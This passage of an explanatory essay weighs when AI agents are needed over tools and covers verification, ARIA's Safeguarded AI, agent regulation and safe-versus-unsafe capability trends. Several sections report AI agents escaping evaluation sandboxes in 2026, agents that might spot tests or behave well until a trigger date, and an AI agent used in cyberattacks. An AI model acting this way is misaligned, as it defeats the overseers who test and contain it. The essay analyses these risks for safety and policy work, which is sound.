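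Ngo replies that there is no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice. The merged system might then be given a goal such as maximising shareholder value, which Drexler agrees would be dangerous. But Ngo thinks that, if both existed, superintelligent services would be much less likely than superintelligent agents to cause a catastrophe.

Drexler's model has proved less accurate as a forecast than the objections to it, because companies already use general agents. Whether people need those agents is a separate question that depends on the task.

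### Three tests for a task

An agent's advantage over a tool comes mainly from three features of the work.

- **Open-ended action.** The system has to choose among actions in the outside world that nobody could list beforehand. If the useful actions fit on a short list, engineers can write rules for each of them.
- **Speed.** The decision has to take effect before a person could read and approve it.
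- **A long chain of dependent steps.** Each step depends on what the one before it turned up, so nobody can approve the whole plan in advance. If a person spends ten minutes on each of 200 steps, the checking alone takes over 33 hours.

A task with none of these features needs only a tool. A task that only requires speed needs an automatic controller, like the one in the infusion pump, but not general intelligence. A task that only requires a long chain of steps is often harmless if the steps stay inside a computer and people can check the result. A general agent has a large advantage on tasks that combine open-ended action with one of the other features, but proofs about its effects are also hardest to obtain for these tasks.

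| Task | Open-ended action? | Too fast for review? | Long chain of steps? | What could do the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | No | No | No | A predictor |
| Drug discovery | Little | No | Yes, with natural pauses for review | Tools at each stage |
| Weather forecasting | No | No | Only inside the computer | A predictor |
| Mathematical proof | No | No | Yes | A search and a proof checker |
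| Software hardening | Some, mostly on a copy of the program | Seldom | Yes | An isolated agent whose patches people or programs check |
| Grid balancing | No | Partly | Partly | Schedules from a tool, and a narrow controller for the fast part |
| Defence against autonomous cyberattack | Partly | Yes | Yes | Automatic responses from an approved list, and possibly an agent |

### Proteins, drugs and the weather

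A program that predicts a protein's structure turns a sequence of amino acids into coordinates for the protein's atoms, which have no effect until a scientist uses them. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also estimates how strongly a candidate drug will bind to its target, again without taking any action.

Drug discovery as a whole takes many dependent steps, but they are slow. In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, which AI tools helped discover as a treatment for lung scarring. The 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. On average, lung capacity rose by about 98 ml at the highest dose and fell by about 20 ml on placebo. This is encouraging, although the groups were small.

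Amdahl's law is a reason to keep people in this process. If a committee takes two days to approve a twelve-week trial, removing the committee saves about 2 per cent of the time. An agent that ran a laboratory overnight would save more time, but most of that work follows set protocols, so it does not need open-ended action.

Weather forecasting is the clearest example of an important task that a tool can do without being an autonomous agent. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned model alongside its physics-based one, and it reported improvements of up to 20 per cent on some measures. The model forecasts six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, each dependent on the last, but none requires interacting with the world. Publishing the forecast also doesn't change the weather. Gwern points out that route planners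 lack this advantage, because drivers follow their advice and so change the traffic.

### Mathematics and software

Proving a theorem may take thousands of dependent steps, with many dead ends, but the whole search can happen inside a computer. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (summer 2026) presents ten results from an internal version of the model Astra, each of which solves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced advances in mathematics.

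The cost was low, although accounts differ. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 worth of tokens in total. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, understood the figure as up to $2,000 per problem. He also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success, so the results don't show how often the method works.

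Software hardening means finding and repairing a program's weaknesses before attackers use them. It takes many steps, because a system has to run the program and use each result to choose what to try next. Autonomous systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43 of them in the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. According to Willison, Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens in 2026 to find cryptographic weaknesses with its model Mythos Preview.

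Here an agent is much more useful than a tool that proposes one command at a time. But it can work on a copy of the program and produce a patch that people can examine before release, so it needs freedom inside the copy but very little outside it.

### Electricity grids and cyberattacks

Grid operators have to keep electricity supply equal to demand at every moment. They can schedule power stations a day ahead, which leaves time for a person to review a tool's suggestions. There is no time for that review when a fault occurs. When the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, less than half a minute passed between the first large losses of generation and the blackout.

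The fast part of grid balancing needs automatic control, but the controller only has to adjust known generators, batteries and switches within known limits. A general agent would add risk without adding speed. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 version of the thesis behind ARIA's programme, lists grid balancing among the uses where verified AI could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, though this figure is a forecast.

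Defending against an autonomous attacker is the hardest of these tasks to do without an agent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Such an attacker can try a new route within seconds of being blocked, so a defender who waits for human approval at each step will often be too late.

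Even so, defenders can do much of the work beforehand by hardening their software. During an attack, they can let a program immediately take actions they approved in advance, such as disconnecting a machine or cancelling a password. Drexler describes this kind of fast response. It still needs limits, since a false alarm that cut a hospital off from its records could injure patients. Tools remain a poor substitute for agents for tracking a new kind of intruder through an unfamiliar network, because that task combines open-ended action, speed and a long chain of steps.

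### Checking the product instead of the producer

Several of these tasks allow a compromise in which a general system searches freely for a product, such as a proof, a program or a controller, and people use the product only if a small, trusted program can verify it. This works because checking a product is often much easier than finding it. For example, factoring 8,051 into 83 × 97 takes some effort, but anybody can confirm the answer with one multiplication. The verified compiler CompCert uses the same method when it checks the output of unverified code.

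OpenAI's ten results are an example of this in mathematics. The model found each argument, and people used the same model to turn it into a manuscript. The model then wrote a formal version for Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. In October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection of results, many of which also have machine-checked proofs.

Without a formal proof, someone has to read the argument to check it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems in ordinary mathematical prose, and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Checking a formal proof in Lean removes most of that work, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about.

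ARIA's original 2024 thesis applied this division of labour to systems that act. Ammann describes its aim as building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

1. People write a world model and a specification for one task, with help from AI.
2. A general AI searches for a controller, and for a certificate that makes the controller's safety easy to check.
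3. A small checker tests the certificate against the model and the specification.
4. If the certificate passes, the controller goes into use. The general AI does not.

Take a much simplified grid that should run at 50 hertz, and let x be its deviation from that value. Suppose the AI finds a controller that halves the deviation every second, while unforeseen events add at most 0.05 hertz. The next deviation, x′, then satisfies

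|x′| ≤ ½|x| + 0.05.

The AI gives the number 0.1 as its certificate. If |x| is at most 0.1, then |x′| is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so a grid that starts within 0.1 hertz of its target stays there. This is an invariant, like the pump's, and checking it takes one line, no matter how long the AI took to find it. For real systems, which have many variables, Ammann expects the certificate itself to be a neural network that is hard to find but much easier to check.

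ARIA has since moved its main effort to verification tools and cybersecurity, and according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. That decision doesn't affect the reasoning behind the design, but the programme will now produce less evidence about how well the design works for power grids.

### What the check leaves open

A check of this kind covers only the product. If a system broke out of its sandbox, took someone else's computing power and then returned a correct proof, Lean would still accept it. The escapes from evaluations in 2026 make this a practical concern. OpenAI published the model's narration of its thinking with each of the ten results, but this is the model's own account, and no checker confirms it.

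The system also chooses which valid product to hand over. If 1,000 controllers satisfy the grid's specification, the system may pick one that meets every stated safety standard but favours a particular supplier. This choice matters a great deal for software, because specifications usually leave something out, but hardly at all for proofs, since any valid proof establishes the theorem.

Ammann notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people must then audit very carefully. The AI that produces the proofs needs separate precautions, such as a sandbox and a verified framework that limits its actions. These are easier to apply to it than to the hospital agent, because searching for proofs doesn't require sending emails or reading live records.

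### Restricting agents by law

If many valuable tasks don't need autonomous agents, governments could restrict the most dangerous agents without giving up too much of value. Michael Cohen and co-authors proposed such restrictions in *Science* in 2024. They were concerned about long-term planning agents, which could plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Osogami (2025) reports in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* their view that such agents might deceive people and take control away from them, and that regulators should not permit developers to build dangerously capable ones.

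The argument depends on agents being hard to test. A test in the real world could itself cause the disaster, and a capable agent might recognise an artificial test and behave well until it was over. A good result would therefore be weak evidence of safety. This supports caution about very capable agents, but it applies less to an agent that could do little damage even if it tried.

A law also needs a measurable boundary. According to Osogami, the only specific one that Cohen and his co-authors suggest is the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act uses the same measure, and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,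 this gives about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the Act's threshold.

Osogami objects that this measure misses computation during use, which increasingly accounts for agents' planning ability. He proposes limiting how many actions in a row an agent may take without human involvement, whatever its design. In the simplest version, once experience shows that runs of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk, regulators may treat runs of up to T actions as low-risk and allow them. The rule needs no world model because it limits an agent's actions, which are easier to observe than its effects on the world.

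Experience is weak evidence for the rule, however. After a million harmless runs, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk is below about 3 in a million per run. A company that then started a million runs a day could not rule out three disasters a day. Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a set date, which would make its record even weaker evidence.

Actions are also hard to count, because a single command can start a program that takes thousands of further steps, and one agent can leave notes that let the next continue its work. Osogami describes similar problems with limits on computation during use. Regulators could reduce these problems by counting every action that reaches the outside world, including those of any program the agent starts, and by treating agents that share notes as a single agent.

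A limit of this kind would hardly hinder weather forecasting or protein prediction, and would hinder mathematics only a little, since the steps stay inside the computer. It would hinder software development more, because long autonomous runs are already valuable there. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If companies had to stop such an agent every few dozen steps, they would lose much of the time saved, and many would look for ways around the rule. An exemption for work in a secure sandbox would preserve most of the benefit, provided that the agent cannot escape the sandbox.

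Competition is the main obstacle to any stricter limit. Ngo thinks it unwise to rely on global coordination to stop people from building powerful agents. Karnofsky had the same worry but thought the right response was security measures to stop people from releasing agents to gain power, because such people are already ignoring ordinary caution and are unlikely to use a theory of safe goals.

Cyber defence is the best candidate for an exception, because if only careful developers refrain from building autonomous agents, defenders could be slower than attackers. The exception could still be narrow. A defensive agent might act without approval only on its owner's network, only in ways that people can reverse, and only for the few minutes it takes someone to respond.

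## Is safe capability developing as fast as unsafe capability?

Whether defenders need their own autonomous agents depends partly on how fast attackers' tools improve compared with the tools that stop them. For AI as a whole, the similar comparison is between unsafe and safe capability. Here, unsafe capability means what AI systems can do without any guarantee about their behaviour, even if they usually behave well. Safe capability means what they can do while a proof, a verified checker or a restricted design limits the harm. If unsafe capability grows much faster, companies will have strong reasons to give agents important work long before anyone can bound what those agents might do.

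### Why the order matters as well as the speed

The idea of differential technological development goes back at least to 2002, when Bostrom used the term in *Existential Risks* for delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. He argued that bans on commercially valuable technologies are almost impossible to enforce completely, at least where the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. People can, however, influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order.

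Suppose a new kind of cyberattack will become possible in 24 months and a defence against it in 30. Nobody will be able to stop the attack for six months. If extra funding shortens the work on the defence by a quarter, the defence will be ready in 22.5 months, before the attack is possible. If better AI instead doubles the speed of both projects, the attack will be possible in 12 months and the defence in 15. This shortens the dangerous period to three months, but gives people a year less to prepare for it.

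Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues take climate policy as their model in *Differential technology development* (2022), because low-emission energy reduces the harm from fossil fuels. They suggest considering a whole range of technologies together to decide which to delay and which to bring forward. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from another technology, and each kind has a counterpart among the proposals for AI agents.

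- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Training an agent not to care how long it runs would be one.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without modifying its source, as a verified firewall does.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefits with less risk. A system that only predicts is a substitute where people can act on its predictions.

The approach works only if people can tell in advance which technologies reduce risk and can influence when they are developed. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg warns that general-purpose technologies are hard to classify because their effects are mixed. AI is an example, since a model that is better at writing proofs is probably also better at finding flaws in other people's software. Bostrom himself listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, despite its dangers,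 because it could help people manage other dangers.

### How far agents get without a guarantee

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives the systems tasks that people have also done, and measures each task's length by how long people took. It then fits a curve relating success rate to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent.

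A system's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose a system completes 70 per cent of tasks that take people 8 hours and 30 per cent of tasks that take them 64 hours. If its success rate follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve on a logarithmic scale of task length, its horizon is about 23 hours at 50 per cent success, 4 hours at 80 per cent and 5 minutes at 99 per cent.

METR had warned that its tasks no longer measured the longest horizons. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new set that includes tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the main results. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person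 about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every four months in METR's earlier chart. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of cyberattack skills also show rapid progress.

In the update, METR also tested models' judgement, and the results were much weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is vaguely defined or takes months to show.

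Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that such charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. Machine-scored tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. Naam compares their results with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of any employee's job. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether a step has worked.

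Progress may also be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and unreleased models, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises its report. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, again with wide uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause.

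METR notes that the index behind this estimate may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress was steady apart from one jump.

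### What people can verify

Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. They trace this range to a single 2025 study, which translated agents' plans into formal models and checked every state. The number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If each action doubles the number of states, 30 actions lead to about a billion states and 300 actions to about 10^90. A computer twice as fast could then check plans only one action longer in the same time. None of the 38 studies they surveyed applied this method to realistic tasks with hundreds of actions.

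The limit of 5 to 30 actions applies to exhaustively checking a whole plan, and other methods don't have it. The invariant that keeps the pump's total at or below 40 mg covers sequences of any length, and a monitor such as AgentSpec does the same small amount of work for each action, however many came before. AgentProof, which checks an agent's workflow before it runs, can handle diagrams with 5,000 steps in under a second. In 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27 per cent and missing human approval in 55 per cent. But it needs the whole workflow in advance, and most agents decide what to do as they go.

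Checking becomes harder again when several agents work together. For a single agent, one common kind of check takes polynomial time in the size of the model. For several agents running at once, it is PSPACE-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. One version is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always determine what a group of agents could bring about together if each remembers everything it has seen but sees only part of the situation. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case, because language-model agents don't observe each other's reasoning. As with Rice's theorem, engineers can still verify particular groups that they design to be simple.

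The results for programming are better. DafnyBench is a set of Dafny programs and specifications that lack the hints the verifier needs. DafnyPro, a system built on language models, supplies hints that complete the proof in 86 per cent of cases, up from a previous best of 70 per cent. Kan and colleagues' agent later proved every lemma in its test on Iris, which is more difficult material.

Philipp found that AI reduced the supervision needed for verified security software by a factor of 20 to 40. If a factor of 30 applied to the seL4 proof, which took roughly 20 person-years, the work would take about eight person-months. Nobody has shown that such a reduction is possible for seL4. Philipp's software was different, and proofs about a kernel may need more human help.

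Proof writing should continue to benefit from general progress in AI, because a program can check the answer. Specification writing is less likely to benefit in this way. Dantas and colleagues report that language models' translations into temporal logic had the right meaning in 44 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. Choosing what to specify and deciding whether a model of the world is good enough also take the kind of judgement at which METR found AI models weakest.

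### Comparing quantities without a common unit

The available figures measure different things.

| Measure | Recent figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | About a working week | Whether the system does harm along the way |
| Length of fully checked plans | 5 to 30 actions | Methods whose cost does not depend on length |
| Success on DafnyBench | 86 per cent | Whether the specification is right |
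| Supervision for verified security software | 20 to 40 times less than by hand | Other kinds of software, and all physical effects |

How much time 30 actions cover depends on what counts as an action. The hospital agent takes 1,000 steps a day, so 30 actions cover about 43 minutes, far less than a working week. If one action were "carry out this approved operation", 30 actions could keep a surgeon busy for weeks. Time horizons and proofs also describe different achievements, because a system can have a long time horizon while failing half its tasks, whereas a valid proof covers every case in its model.

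Growth rates can be compared without a common unit, since each quantity is measured against its own starting point. Suppose that unsafe capability doubles every 4 months and safe capability every 8. Over two years, the first doubles six times and grows 64-fold, while the second doubles three times and grows 8-fold. The ratio between them therefore grows eightfold. After t months in general, it has grown by a factor of

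2^(t/4) / 2^(t/8) = 2^(t/8).

The 4-month doubling time is close to METR's figure, but the 8-month one is invented, because nobody has measured a doubling time for safe capability. Only one study has measured the length of fully checked plans, so there is no trend yet, and a success rate above 50 per cent can't double.

A growing ratio also matters less for some safeguards than for others. If engineers prove that a firewall lets through only authorised messages, the proof holds for any sequence of messages, so the firewall doesn't have to improve every four months to remain useful. A stronger attacker can only try to get around it, for instance through the hardware or the people who hold the passwords. Human review of an agent's plans has no such guarantee, and it becomes harder each time the agent improves because the plans get longer and more complicated.

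*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. It compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a combined score for general capability and found that the two often rise together. On such a benchmark, a larger model looks safer even if nobody has done any safety research, so a company could present ordinary progress in capability as progress on safety.

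More recent benchmarks for agents count a task only if the agent completes it and obeys the rules. Dantas and colleagues cite one from 2026 on which the best agent did both in fewer than 40 per cent of tasks. On another, for agents that control robots or simulated bodies, an agent designed for safety did much better than ordinary agents. Both studies are preprints. The most informative test keeps the model fixed and changes only the safeguard, so that any improvement can't come from a more capable model. Kamath and colleagues ran such a test with Qwen3-32B, and the safeguard Agent-C roughly doubled the share of shop tasks the model completed within the rules.

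### Why ARIA cancelled its machine-learning track

The British agency ARIA had to decide how to respond when general AI progressed faster than the safety work it was funding. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to show that AI could control things like power grids under mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan was to give one non-profit £18 million to develop the machine-learning part. In the first phase, up to five teams had three and a half months to write full proposals.

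ARIA stopped the process in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same. He now thought that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon appear in general models anyway. He told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

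The £18 million went to the programme's verification tools instead, and ARIA widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of agents. For the first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall for connections between two points on the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to rely on dedicated wires, but many of their connections now run over the internet, where AI is enabling more people to attack them. There was also a precedent in HACMS, a DARPA programme in which formally verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security experts on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

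Ammann, who took over as director, gives a second reason for the change in the programme's 2026 thesis. She considers timely international agreement on verified gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. She thinks people's ability to verify software has not kept pace with AI's ability to write it.

This decision could be good news for verification. If general models learn to write proofs, safety researchers get that ability almost free and can spend their money on what the models lack. ARIA is publishing its tools as open source, and Dalrymple hopes AI companies will train their models on them. Feedback from a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than feedback from ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Training on this feedback would make models better at proofs, which would make the tools more useful.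 The results from Kan and colleagues and from Philipp, both published after the decision, support Dalrymple's forecast.

A less encouraging reading is that safety work now has to follow the direction of general AI development. ARIA gave up building a specialised system because companies with other aims were moving faster. It now depends on those companies' models, and Ammann lists whether they will remain reasonably steerable until 2030 as an open question. The programme ends in 2027. The same progress that makes proofs easier to produce also makes attackers more capable, so it doesn't automatically improve the ratio of safe to unsafe capability.

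ARIA's choice seems right for an organisation with £18 million to spend. It could hardly have outpaced the leading companies, and a small trusted checker removes the need to trust the AI that writes the proofs. But easier proofs help much more with verifying a firewall than a hospital agent, because engineers can state precisely what a firewall has to do. For the hospital agent, writing the specification and building the world model are still the slow parts. ARIA continues to fund research on languages for modelling complicated systems. Its demonstrations start with cybersecurity, and Ammann hopes to extend them to richer systems, including medical devices, as the tools mature.

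### The brakes of 2026

Developers can also improve the ratio by slowing down. After agents broke out of evaluations in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and called for safety cases before frontier training runs.

By the start of December, these measures had not visibly slowed progress. METR estimates that in October 2026, after Anthropic's pause and its chief executive's public call to slow down, Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, although it has little confidence in that conclusion. Progress might have been even faster without the pauses, but the published data aren't enough to tell. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

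Short pauses have little effect on an exponential trend. If a capability doubles every 3.6 months, a two-week pause leaves it less than 10 per cent below where it would have been. In the example with doubling times of 4 and 8 months, developers would have to pause half the time to keep the ratio constant, while verification researchers worked without a break. A pause can still be worthwhile if, for instance, it gives a company time to repair a faulty sandbox, which may prevent a specific accident even if the long-term trend stays the same.

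A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Aircraft and nuclear plants have safety cases, but their engineers can examine the design. Before a training run, the network does not exist, so nobody can test it or prove anything about its weights. A safety case at that stage would have to rest mainly on what surrounds the network. Containment verification suits this purpose because its theorem holds for any AI, including one that has not been trained. The developer would also need evidence that the AI has no other route to the outside.

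Requiring safety cases could change the order in which capabilities arrive, since developers would need the safeguard before the training run. The size of the change would depend on who judges the safety case and whether they can refuse permission. If developers approve their own safety cases, commercial pressure will affect the result, and that pressure is growing. Anthropic, for example, recently sold shares to the public for the first time, according to Newsroom America.

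### What could change the ratio

Funding is the easiest thing to change because it doesn't need everybody's agreement. Sandberg observes that a dangerous technology can spread if a single developer misjudges it, but that a useful safeguard likewise needs only one willing funder, even if all the others mistakenly turn it down. He also notes that new areas of research often produce large gains from small investments. Specifications and world models are good candidates for funding, since general progress seems to help them least.

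Early spending on a technology can make it cheaper for later users. The price of solar panels fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped doubled. If verified software followed the same pattern, ten doublings would reduce its cost to about 11 per cent of the starting level. Verified software may not follow this pattern, because each specification is partly new work, but shared libraries of proofs and specifications would bring it closer.

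Liability would give companies a financial reason to pay for assurance. Suppose a proof costs £2 million and reduces the chance of a £100 million accident from 5 to 1 per cent. The proof prevents £4 million of expected damage, so it is worth buying. But a company that pays for only 40 per cent of the damage would save just £1.6 million, so it won't buy the proof. Full liability corrects this for ordinary accidents, but not for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Sandberg finds that businesses often avoid areas where they fear lawsuits, so liability may also slow the riskiest products without a formal ban.

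**Required assurance** would be more direct. A regulator could demand a machine-checked proof wherever engineers know how to write the specification, starting with firewalls, cryptography and the software that carries out agents' requests. The regulator would need good reason to believe that the proof applies to the product on sale. Ammann counts this among the programme's unsolved problems, particularly where a company wants to keep its code secret. Requiring a minimum score on a safety benchmark would be easier to introduce, but if the benchmark mostly tracks general capability, companies could meet the requirement by building a more powerful model.

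Sandberg warns that safety features added late often fail. For example, from the 1960s the United States required locks on its nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. The military resented the locks, introduced them slowly, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

**Agreements on pace** would directly slow unsafe capability. In Sandberg's survey of past bans, restrictions tended to work when a technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, and when a single authority could decide and enforce. Training a leading AI model meets the first condition because it takes a very large data centre, but it fails the other two because demand is high and several companies and governments are competing. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers meet none of the three.

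Rivals would also need a way to check that the others were keeping to an agreement. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders with internal access can measure a company's rate of progress. But Anthropic could remove whatever it considered confidential from the published report, and a competitor would want to see that evidence before deciding whether to slow down. One solution would be to let inspectors see everything and publish only whether the company had stayed within the agreed limit. The inspectors would need a measure of progress that all sides accept, and METR's tests show how quickly such a measure can go out of date.
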